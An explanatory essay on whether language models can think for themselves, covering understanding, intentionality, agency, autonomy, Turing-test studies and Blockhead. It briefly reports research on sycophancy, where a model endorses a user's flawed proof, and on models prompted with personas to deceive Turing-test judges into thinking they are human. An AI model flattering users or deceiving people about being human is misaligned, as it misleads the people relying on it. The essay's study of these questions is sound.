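# Can a program think for itself? The arguments about machine understanding, intentionality and agency

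## What it would mean for a program to think for itself

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether a machine could think. Part of the argument is about whether a complex enough program comes to think for itself, so that its conclusions belong to it and not only to the people who built it. Supporters point to what programs can do or to how their parts are organised. Opponents reply that a program only does what its construction determines, that its symbols mean nothing to it, or that it has no aims. The debate draws on the philosophy of mind and language and on Immanuel Kant's account of using one's own reason. Since about 2020, *language models* have given the debate a concrete case. These are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text and usually train further to answer, reason or act.

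An invented example, the proof case, illustrates the dispute. A user gives a language model a short algebra proof, says that it is correct, and asks for help with the wording. The company running the service has also said that the proof is correct, in instructions placed before the conversation. Line six divides both sides of an equation by a − b, but nothing earlier in the proof rules out that a and b are equal. If they are equal, this step divides by zero and the proof fails. The program's reply points out the gap.

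If a student had done this, most people would call it thinking for oneself, since the student was right and both authorities had said otherwise. But division by a concealed zero is an old trick in school algebra, the usual way of "proving" that 1 equals 2, and the text the model learned from very probably contains many examples of it. The company may also have rewarded the model in training for catching errors, in which case the model was complying with the company when it appeared to defy the user. Researchers already study the opposite outcome, in which a model goes along with whatever the user believes. This tendency is called sycophancy, and *BrokenMath* (2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, for measuring it in theorem proving.

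### Four questions in one

The phrase "think for itself" combines four separate questions: whether the program understands the proof, whether its states are about the proof, whether it acts for a goal, and whether the judgement is its own.

Understanding a proof means grasping what its lines mean, not just handling them correctly. A pupil who has memorized a proof can write it out without a mistake, yet be lost when the teacher changes the letters. People disagree about what a pupil who understands the proof has that this one lacks. Some hold that it is only the ability to handle a wide enough range of cases correctly. This view goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation.

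Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence. A right answer is only provisional evidence of competence, since the question may have been in the model's training data or the model may have relied on a surface pattern. A wrong answer doesn't prove incompetence, because something unrelated to the skill may have caused the error. For the proof case, this suggests hiding the zero somewhere unfamiliar, then supplying a proof in which the division is legitimate, and seeing whether the replies depend on the mathematics or on the proof's appearance. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Functional understanding is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and Lin credits current models with a good deal of it.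 Lin denies that they have human-like understanding, which is embodied and tied to experience. The distinction is useful but doesn't settle the dispute, because a functionalist, who defines a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of, will ask why the second kind should be necessary.

Whether the program's states are about the proof is a question of *intentionality*, the philosophical term for aboutness. The term isn't specific to intending to act, since beliefs and memories are also about things. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the examples of a belief about the weather in South Bend, a blue stripe on a map that stands for a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge. The stripe stands for the river only because mapmakers and readers take it that way. This is *derived* intentionality, which comes from someone else's thoughts or practices. A state has *original* intentionality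 if it is about something in its own right, as most people suppose human thoughts are. Franz Brentano, who brought the notion into modern philosophy in 1874, held that only minds have intentionality. Maps and fuel gauges seem to be counterexamples, and Speaks thinks the best defence of Brentano is to restrict the claim to original intentionality.

The program's reply certainly has derived intentionality, because it is in English and English speakers read it as being about line six. It is an open question whether anything inside the program is about line six, regardless of how readers interpret the output. Such a thing would have to be a *representation*, meaning an inner state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong, as a gauge stuck at "full" is wrong about the tank. Using a proof as the example adds another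 difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry notes that thoughts can be about numbers, which may not exist in space and time, so it is far from obvious what it would take for any state, in a person or a program, to be about them.

*Agency* is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions that suit the circumstances. Someone who finds the front door locked and walks round to the back is exercising agency, but a door that swings shut in the wind is not. The standard account in philosophy, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, ties agency to acting intentionally and for reasons. The theory that usually goes with it requires that the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause the action in the right way. An event can be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, a person who switches on a light,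 and so alerts a burglar, meant to switch on the light but not to alert the burglar. In the proof case, the program produced a string of characters, but whether it also *warned the user* depends on whether it had some goal to which the warning was a means. The entry also describes a weaker notion, minimal agency, which does not require an organism or system to have inner representations. A program that lacked agency on the standard account could therefore still have minimal agency.

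Whether the judgement is the program's own is a question of *autonomy*, a word that engineers and Kantians use for very different things. Engineers mean operating without supervision. *Recital 12* of the European Union's AI Act uses the word in a similar way, explaining autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. A robot vacuum cleaner that does the floors while the household is out is autonomous in this sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes this autonomy from agency, because a program can have high autonomy merely by running calculations in the background with no user watching.

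For Kant, autonomy means living by principles one gives oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* entry compares a state whose citizens make their own laws with a state under occupation. The opposite of autonomy is *heteronomy*, in which the governing principle or goal comes from elsewhere. Kant calls a related failing *minority*, the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. A cashier who gives the right change because a camera is watching follows the shop's rule, while one who would do it anyway, because she thinks cheating is wrong for anybody, follows her own. Her principle must apply to everyone, because Kantian autonomy is not doing as one pleases. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* entry describes it as an ability to lay down universally valid principles, together with being bound only by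 principles that originate in one's own reason.

*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this contrast as one between weak autonomy, which is choosing the means to a goal that others have set, and strong autonomy, which includes setting the goals and values. The program in the proof case sent its reply without anyone approving it first, which is enough for autonomy in the engineers' sense but doesn't establish autonomy in Kant's.

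Answering one of the four questions doesn't automatically answer the others. A pupil may understand a proof and still just repeat the teacher's verdict on it. A map is about a city but doesn't act. Still, some of the answers depend on others. On the standard account, an agent needs beliefs and desires, which are states about something. It is also hard to see how a verdict on a proof could be one's own without some grasp of the proof.

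Consciousness, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the program, is a fifth question. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness and aboutness depend on each other or are separate aspects of mind, a question raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* entry. People who go by behaviour or functional organisation can credit a program with understanding without considering experience. John Searle, the best-known defender of the view that no program understands, held that only a being capable of conscious states has original intentionality. Lin defines human-like understanding to include experience. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Anyone who thinks understanding requires consciousness therefore has a quick answer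 to the proof case, while everyone else has to look at how the program works.

### Rules, weights and agents

The oldest kind of program is a list of explicit rules that people wrote. For example, a hand-written proof checker might have a rule that whenever a line divides by an expression, the program searches the earlier lines for a statement that the expression is not zero and prints a warning if it finds none. Such a checker would catch the gap in line six, but nobody would call it independent, because it only applies a rule the programmer thought of. The AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

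A trained neural network contains no such line. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units carries a number, its *weight*. A unit multiplies every input x by the weight w of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Developers choose the arrangement of the units and a measure of error, the *loss*. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights, example after example, to reduce the loss. Large models have billions of weights. If a language model catches the division by zero, it does so because of how those weights work together, and no programmer put the rule there. Many claims that programs think independently start from this fact, but it supports them less than it seems to, since a rule that nobody wrote down can still come entirely from outside the program.

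A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, mention a common scheme that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In *pretraining*, developers run the network over a body of text that often contains trillions of words. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next in the text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. To generate text, software picks a token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Because the choice of token often involves chance, Lin separates the distribution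 a model has learned from any particular sample of it. The proof case describes one sample, and on another run the same program might polish the wording and leave line six as it was.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system of this kind cannot reason or understand because it only predicts text. The argument is wrong to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, but its failure is not evidence that the system does understand.

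Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the flawed proof, it might simply write line twelve. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant or a reasoner. Developers train the model on sample prompts paired with good answers. They also ask people to judge its outputs and adjust the weights to make the preferred kinds more likely, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For reasoning models, they also set problems whose answers a machine can check, let the model generate long intermediate text, and strengthen whatever led to correct results. In the proof example, raters who enjoy agreement would push a model towards calling the proof correct, while training on checkable mathematics would push it towards finding the gap.

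Lin stresses that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a detachable filter over a neutral core. Some of the political censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is in its weights, and some is in separate filters on the company's servers. This bears directly on whose judgement the program delivers, because there is no untrained program underneath with its own view of line six.

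Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. At each step of a conversation, the software feeds the network an updated *context*, the text of instructions, messages and retrieved documents. If the user answers that line six is fine, that sentence enters the context and may alter the next reply, but the network itself doesn't change. The context is gone when the conversation ends, unless the product stores notes outside the model and inserts them into later prompts, or the company uses its logs to train a later version. A mathematician who finds a gap in a proof usually learns something from it, but finding one leaves the model's weights unchanged.

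An *AI agent* is a language model given tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompt, treats certain outputs as commands, executes them, puts the results into the next prompt and repeats. With this setup, the program in the proof case could substitute 1 for both a and b, run the calculation, get an error and save a corrected proof to the user's files. The tools and harness can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave the model Codex access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. So if anything here thinks, it may be the whole system and not the network alone, though calling that system an "agent" does not establish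 that it has agency.

As of December 2026 such systems work through long problems, write and run code, browse the web, and interact with people and with one another. Van Duijn and colleagues list medicine, logistics and finance among the fields in which the systems assist users. Lin reports that PaperQA2, an agent that retrieves and reads scientific papers, answered questions about the literature with 85.2 per cent precision, against 73.8 per cent for PhD-level experts with full internet access. Keller and Eisenmann record gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and machine-found proofs have since gone far beyond competition problems. Spotting a missing condition in a page of algebra is easier, and defenders of the main positions agree that a program can do it, but they disagree about what has happened when it does.

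| Position | Verdict on the proof case |
|---|---|
| Behaviour settles the matter | If replies like this one hold up under varied and searching questions, the program thinks. Nothing hidden inside it could overturn that. |
| The right organisation is enough | The reply alone decides nothing. The program understands if its inner states play the role that grasping the proof plays in a person. |
| No program understands | The program has manipulated symbols by their form. The reply is correct, and all the understanding is on the user's side. |
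| Meaning needs a link to the world | The reply is about the proof in its own right only if the program's states connect with what the words stand for. Whether human-written text can supply the connection is contested. |
| Kant's idea, turned against the machine | The standard by which the program rejected line six came from its makers. It ignored one director in obedience to another. |
| Kant's idea, turned in the machine's favour | The gap is a gap for any reasoner. A program that held itself to that standard against its instructions, and could make the standard its own, would be starting to think for itself. |

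## The view that behaviour settles the question

If behaviour settles the question, a program thinks if its replies hold up under the kind of questioning that would convince us a person thinks. René Descartes described such a test in 1637, in Part Five of the *Discourse on the Method* (available in English at the online library IntraText), and was sure that no machine could pass it. He imagined machines that look and move like human beings and proposed two ways to tell them from real people.

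Descartes's first test is conversation. He grants that a machine could utter words, even words that suit what someone does to it. It might ask what you want if you touch it in one place and cry out in pain if you touch it in another. But he thinks it could not vary its words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. His second test is range. A machine might do some things better than any of us, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it worked by the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

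Descartes bases both tests on the argument that reason is an all-purpose instrument, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. He thinks it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to contain enough arrangements for all the occasions of life. He took success at conversation as the sign of an immaterial soul, but someone who doesn't believe in such souls can still accept the test.

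### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions them in writing and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before.

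Turing had two reasons for replacing the question of whether machines can think. Settling it by looking at how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, and he considered the question itself "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Typed questions separate intellectual from physical abilities, so a machine doesn't lose because it lacks human skin, and they can cover almost any subject. Turing's examples ask for a sonnet, a chess move and a sum. The imagined player takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low, but such a mistake would not hurt a machine's chances in this game.

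Turing admitted that the game is unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a way so unlike ours that it played badly, so losing proves little about whether a machine can think. But if a machine plays well, he said, we needn't worry about this unfairness.

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. People have often taken this figure for a pass mark, but Turing's own standard was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the game was played between a man and a woman. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, say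 that the organisers of a 2014 event mistook the forecast for a pass mark when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed.

The objection from consciousness came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, we could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that another person thinks only by being that person. In practice, we follow a polite convention that everybody thinks. Turing imagined questioning the sonnet-writer aloud about why it chose one phrase over another, and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a string of good answers as mere mechanism. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but denied that we have to solve the mystery before we can say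 whether a machine thinks. His reply is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it is weaker against someone who says that we credit other people with minds partly because their bodies and brains are like ours.

### What happened when researchers ran the game

Cameron Jones and colleagues started with a simpler version of the Turing test, in which a judge talks to one party and says whether it is human. With suitable instructions, GPT-4 passed for human in 54 per cent of conversations and GPT-4o in 77 per cent. In the three-party version, the judge can compare a person and a machine side by side, which should make the machine easier to spot. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported that models could pass this version too, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer game.

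The judges and human witnesses were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each of 1,023 games, a judge exchanged typed messages with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to write as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

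The models' success depended largely on the persona. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games with the persona and 36 per cent with the plain prompt. For LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 56 and 38 per cent. Judges picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included as a check on the judges, in 23 per cent of games. In the replication, where games lasted fifteen minutes, they picked GPT-5 with the persona in 59 per cent.

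It is odd that judges should pick a machine as the human more often than they pick the real person. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, take this as a sign that the test is flawed, since a perfect imitation should score only 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen answer that judges compare each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than the real person does. That seems right, but it means the score depends partly on what the judges expect.

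Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They followed Turing's instructions more closely, set no time limit, and also ran the game with a man and a woman. Interrogators picked out the computer, running GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games, but were right in only 16 of the 37 games with a man and a woman. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but in their own data the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. The model's age and its prompt, which asked for formal replies of at most two sentences, look like better explanations for the difference.

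A Finnish test supports the same conclusion. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with less training text and a wide gap between its written and colloquial forms. Games had no time limit and ran for 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the program from a person, but the judges' accuracy was far below 36 out of 37. Judges who relied on colloquial Finnish as the mark of a person did worse than chance.

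The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that participants saw and had it write its own persona prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen had suggested that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. In this test, ChatGPT 5.2 evidently could work that out, at least well enough for these judges.

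Other researchers have changed the format. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 models into three-minute group chats of four and asked everyone afterwards who was human. Models still sometimes passed for people. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, and people did better there at telling humans from machines.

| Test | Machine | Format | Correct verdicts by people |
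|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | Text, 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | Text, 15 minutes | 41% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Text, no limit | 47% |
| *Human or Machine?* | Speech-to-speech systems | Spoken dialogue | 73% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Text, no limit | 97% |

Some current models do pass Turing's game in its usual modern form, but it is less clear what passing shows. A judge may fail to spot the machine because its words are just like a person's, or because the judge misses the differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases using pairs of written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, one answer by a person and one by a model. A simple statistical classifier using features such as punctuation and typing errors told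 GPT-5's answers from the human ones with 92.5 per cent accuracy. On a scale of sensitivity where zero is guessing, people scored 0.77 when asked to find the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the person's. GPT-5, acting as judge, scored about 2 on both tasks. The answers therefore differed in detectable ways that people mostly missed. These were not live chats, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the San Diego games, but it does show that a machine can pass because of the judge's limits.

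The judges' questions also matter. In the San Diego games, 61 per cent of conversations included small talk, and only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing seems to have expected judges to do. Verdicts were among the most accurate when judges picked a witness as human because it did not know something. Bergen now says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Suppose a judge pasted the flawed algebra from the proof case into both windows, and one witness immediately identified the division by a − b while the other said the algebra looked fine. Many judges would pick the second as the human, and they might well be right. A behavioural test of whether the program understands the proof would need many varied problems and give marks for correct answers, even if they sounded inhuman.

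### From answers to beliefs

Turing avoided the word "think" where he could. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the ordinary vocabulary of belief and desire, and gave an account of when it is justified. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from what its designer built it to do, but for many things it is easier to adopt what Dennett called the *intentional stance*. We assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed an undefended rook, not by tracing currents through its chips.

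Dennett holds that a system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way *is* a believer, and that there is no further fact about whether it really believes anything. A thermostat barely qualifies, since describing it as wanting the room warm doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from its wiring diagram. A language model is a much better candidate. If we say that the program in the proof case believes that you can't divide by zero and wants to find errors, we can predict that it will object when the same fault turns up in a proof about matrices, and that it will withdraw the objection if an earlier line includes the condition that a and b differ. If these predictions are wrong, the claim that it has the belief is wrong too.

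In a five-minute persona test, we would predict much the same replies whether we supposed that the model believes it is a shy nineteen-year-old or that it is trying to pass for one, though the two suppositions ascribe quite different beliefs to it. Dennett would sensibly have us choose whichever predicts more, for example when the prompt changes, so even by his standard one conversation seldom settles what a model believes.

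Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) go further in their book manuscript *Going the Whole Hog*. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans. The argument starts from everyday observation and not from a theory of mind or the details of a neural network:

1. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, it answers. People are good at recognising answers, and they don't need to know how the answerer works inside.
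2. Answering is connected with other mental capacities. To answer a question is to understand it, to draw on something one knows or believes, and to act with the intention of replying.
3. So ChatGPT has understanding, beliefs and intentions.

Here Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence for mental states, not as a definition of them, and they leave consciousness out of the argument. The argument depends heavily on the word "answers". A pocket calculator gives the answer to a sum, and nobody concludes that it has beliefs about numbers. If "answering" covers what the calculator does, we do recognise it reliably, but step 2 is false. If it means what a person does when asked the way to the station, step 2 is plausible, but a sceptic will deny that we can recognise *that* just by reading the screen. Cappelen and Dever resist the idea that we speak loosely or metaphorically when we say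 that ChatGPT answers, and a model that can take follow-up questions and defend or retract what it said is certainly very different from a calculator. Still, our recognition was shown to be reliable with human beings, and whether it is also reliable with programs is the point in dispute. Even people can say things they don't mean, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* discusses a doctor who does so by accident.

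Fictionalists accept nearly all the observations but reject the conclusion. They hold that a user who says "it thinks line six is wrong" is taking part in a make-believe, like a reader who says that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. The statement is correct within the story, although no such detective or thinker exists outside it. This explains why talk about a chatbot's opinions is orderly and useful without assuming that the chatbot has any. It is also consistent with the gap in the proof being real, because the fiction covers only the speaker.

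In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that scientists who ask what a model knows appear to mean it literally, and that we should take them literally unless someone offers a more plausible non-literal reading. It is also hard to see how fictionalism, which treats such talk as make-believe, explains why the talk predicts a program's behaviour so well. Conan Doyle decided what Sherlock Holmes would notice, but nobody decided what a program would notice in a proof it had never encountered.

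### Blockhead

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine to argue that good conversation does not prove intelligence. Its programmers list every opening remark a judge could type within the time allowed and store a sensible reply to each. They do the same for every remark the judge could make next, and continue until they have covered the full length of the test. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. The machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, would pass any test of fixed length. Block argued that it has no intelligence at all, since any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

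Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible conversation, because the list would be too long. Suppose that at each point in a conversation about ten different words could sensibly come next. There are then 10 × 10 = 100 possible two-word sequences, 1,000 three-word sequences, and 10³⁰⁰ versions of a 300-word exchange, which takes two minutes to read aloud. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10²²⁰ conversations. The programmers could save some space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but if the judge writes half the words, they would still need about 10¹⁵⁰ entries.

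Even though Blockhead can't be built, it is a problem for a *definition* of thinking as behaviour of the right sort. A definition states what thinking consists in, so it has to be correct for every case we can coherently describe, including those for which the universe is too small. Suppose we defined knowing French as getting full marks in any French examination. A candidate who had stolen the answers to every possible paper would meet the definition without knowing a word. The definition would be wrong even if nobody could steal that many papers, because the example shows that getting full marks is different from knowing French. Turing could hardly object that Blockhead is unbuildable, since he said that his question was about "imaginable computers" and not about the ones available. A determined behaviourist can consistently insist that Blockhead does think, but few people who understand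 how the machine works will want to say so.

Blockhead is a much weaker objection to the claim that behaviour is *evidence* of thought. Since no real machine can store all the replies, one that converses well on any subject must produce them in some other way, which may involve something worth calling thought. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ weights, far fewer than 10¹⁵⁰. Language models do reproduce some training passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite measurements showing that the models have a limited capacity for memorising and produce text found nowhere in their training data. Descartes supposed that a machine would need a separate arrangement for each occasion, as Blockhead does. He was right that such a machine is impossible in practice, but he didn't foresee one that uses the same parts for every reply.

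A program could do more than look up answers and still not understand them. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who says that models *interpolate*, meaning that they do well on problems close to many training examples and fail on problems further away, so a change of wording can ruin their performance. Conversation alone may not reveal whether a model is looking up answers, interpolating or understanding, which is one reason researchers also examine models' inner states.

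### Explaining the behaviour away

Some sceptics accept that a model's behaviour looks intelligent but argue that the appearance is misleading. Grzankowski and colleagues divide these debunking arguments into two groups and reply to both.

The *robustness strategy* is to look for failures. A model with a certain ability would succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one of them, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it. A tutor reasons this way about a student who does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

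Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures are some evidence, but point out that they can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. The mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also fail in systematic ways. Many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though they know the Ark was Noah's. Some early and small language models made the same mistake. Similarly, a mathematician who overlooks the division by zero in line six still knows that it is illegitimate.

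These replies are fair as long as they aren't used to excuse every failure. The tokenisation explanation is good because we can test it. If we spell the word out with spaces between the letters, the difficulty should shrink. If a model misses the concealed zero whenever the variables have unfamiliar names, its defenders should have a similarly testable explanation. If they don't, the tutor's conclusion is the reasonable one.

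The *etiological strategy* explains how the behaviour came about without mentioning a mind, and argues that we therefore don't need to posit one. In the proof case, the explanation would be that the training text contains this old trick many times over. Grzankowski and colleagues find that both strategies tend to assume what they are meant to prove, and it is easy to see how that happens here, because the student also learned the trick from a textbook. If the student can learn from examples and still understand, a sceptic needs more than the training history to explain why the program can't.

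A model that has learned from human writing will produce sentences about being sad or afraid whether or not it has any feelings, because people often write such sentences, so they are very poor evidence of feeling. Finding a gap in an unfamiliar proof is better evidence of thinking, because copying doesn't guarantee success. This fits the position that Grzankowski and colleagues call modest inflationism. On this view, our ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs, desires and knowledge gives us some reason to ascribe them to language models, because these states may require nothing very deep, though later evidence can overturn that reason. They recommend greater caution about consciousness, which requires more. Machines also lack bodies and brains, but Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that a skin or a circulatory system could matter in principle to having a mind, though they acknowledge that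 others disagree.

### Descartes's test, read strictly

Millière and Buckner begin their survey by remarking that language models appear to challenge Descartes. A 2026 paper, *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, argues that they don't, because people have misunderstood what his test was for. It distinguishes *productivity*, the ability to build endless new sentences from a finite set of parts, from *creativity* in a sense that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew from Descartes. Creative speech is unbounded and suits the situation, but the situation only inclines people to speak and doesn't determine what they say. A person looking at a painting, for example, may comment on the colours, ask about lunch or keep quiet.

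On this account, language models have enormous productivity but no creativity, because identifiable inputs cause their replies, even when the replies are appropriate. The paper extends this point to AI agents. An obvious objection is that human speech also has causes, which are just too complicated to trace. The paper answers with Chomsky's criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained remarks as responses to stimuli. Chomsky argued that calling something a stimulus explains nothing if we can identify it only after hearing the remark.

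That criticism was effective against Skinner, but it shows only that nobody can predict speech from a speaker's surroundings. Speech could still have sufficient causes, some of them inside the speaker. Nobody can predict a language model's reply from the user's message alone either, because the reply also depends on billions of weights and usually on a random choice of tokens. The paper's claim that a chatbot doesn't start conversations is stronger, though "the stimulus" is harder to identify when an agent works for hours on one instruction.

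The strict reading also requires that nothing compelled the reply, which is a question about causes. An examiner with a transcript can check only what Descartes's own wording requires, a fitting reply to whatever anyone says. Turing noticed the problem in 1950 when he discussed computers that make some choices at random. He wrote that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π will look the same. If freedom from the stimulus distinguishes a mind, no conversation, however long, could reveal that freedom, and the objection belongs with Ada Lovelace's complaint that a machine originates nothing.

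## The view that the right organisation is enough, and whether complexity supplies it

Turing returned to Lovelace's objection near the end of the 1950 paper. If she was right, he suggested, a machine responds to an idea from outside as a piano string responds to a hammer, sounding only briefly. He also compared such a machine to an atomic pile, an early type of nuclear reactor, that is too small to keep a reaction going. A neutron entering the pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are below the critical size, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are above it and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be above it too.

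Suppose each neutron leads, on average, to k more. One neutron from outside then produces k in the next generation and k² in the one after, for a total of 1 + k + k² + … If k is less than 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k), so k = 0.9 gives 10 neutrons and k = 0.99 gives 100. If k is 1.01, the total grows without limit, and the thousandth generation contains about 21,000 neutrons.

This is the best argument for the claim that enough complexity yields a mind. When k passes 1, the pile starts to do something that no smaller pile does, even though nobody has added a new ingredient. Someone who finds nothing like a thought in small programs and concludes that no program could think may be making the same mistake as someone who tests small piles and concludes that reactors are impossible.

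But a pile of bricks will never go critical, however large it is. A bigger reactor loses a smaller share of its neutrons because it has less surface for its volume, but this helps only if it contains uranium in a suitable arrangement. The comparison therefore assumes that computers are the right sort of thing. Turing didn't claim otherwise, and described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". He also thought the main obstacle was programming rather than size.

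The philosopher J. R. Lucas discussed the atomic pile in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), a paper best known for arguing from a theorem of logic that minds are not machines. Lucas allowed that Turing might be right about complexity. Above a certain level, a machine might stop being predictable, even in principle, and do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it. It would then "begin to have a mind of its own". But Lucas denied that it would still be a machine in the sense that matters. In that sense, a machine is something we can understand from the operations of its parts, each of which either does what its construction and starting state determine or chooses at random from a fixed set of options. If something built from valves and relays outgrew that description, Lucas thought, people could bring minds into the world by building them as well as by having children.

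This is partly a quarrel about the word "machine", since an engineer who had built a mind would hardly care what Lucas called it. But Lucas's concession is narrower than it sounds, because a language model of any size still fits his description of a machine. Anyone with the weights, the input and the same random numbers could work out the reply, and adding more units only makes the calculation longer. Kant likewise denied that making a mechanism more complicated could make it free. Functionalists, unlike Lucas, see no reason why something whose parts explain its behaviour should lack a mind, since people's parts may well explain their behaviour too.

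### Size, unpredictability and organisation

People who call a program complex enough to think may mean that it is very big, that nobody can predict what it will do, or that its parts work together in an intricate way.

Size alone is unlikely to supply the right organisation. A table of every product up to a million times a million would have 10¹² entries, more than twice the number of weights in LLaMa-3.1-405B. It would correctly answer any question in its range, but no entry affects any other, and it has no entry for 1,000,001 × 2. A child who has learned long multiplication has a method that fits on one page and covers every case. Blockhead has the same weakness as the table, on a far larger scale. Size isn't enough in a neural network either. LLaMa-3.1-405B had the same number of weights before training as after, but it would have produced gibberish before training.

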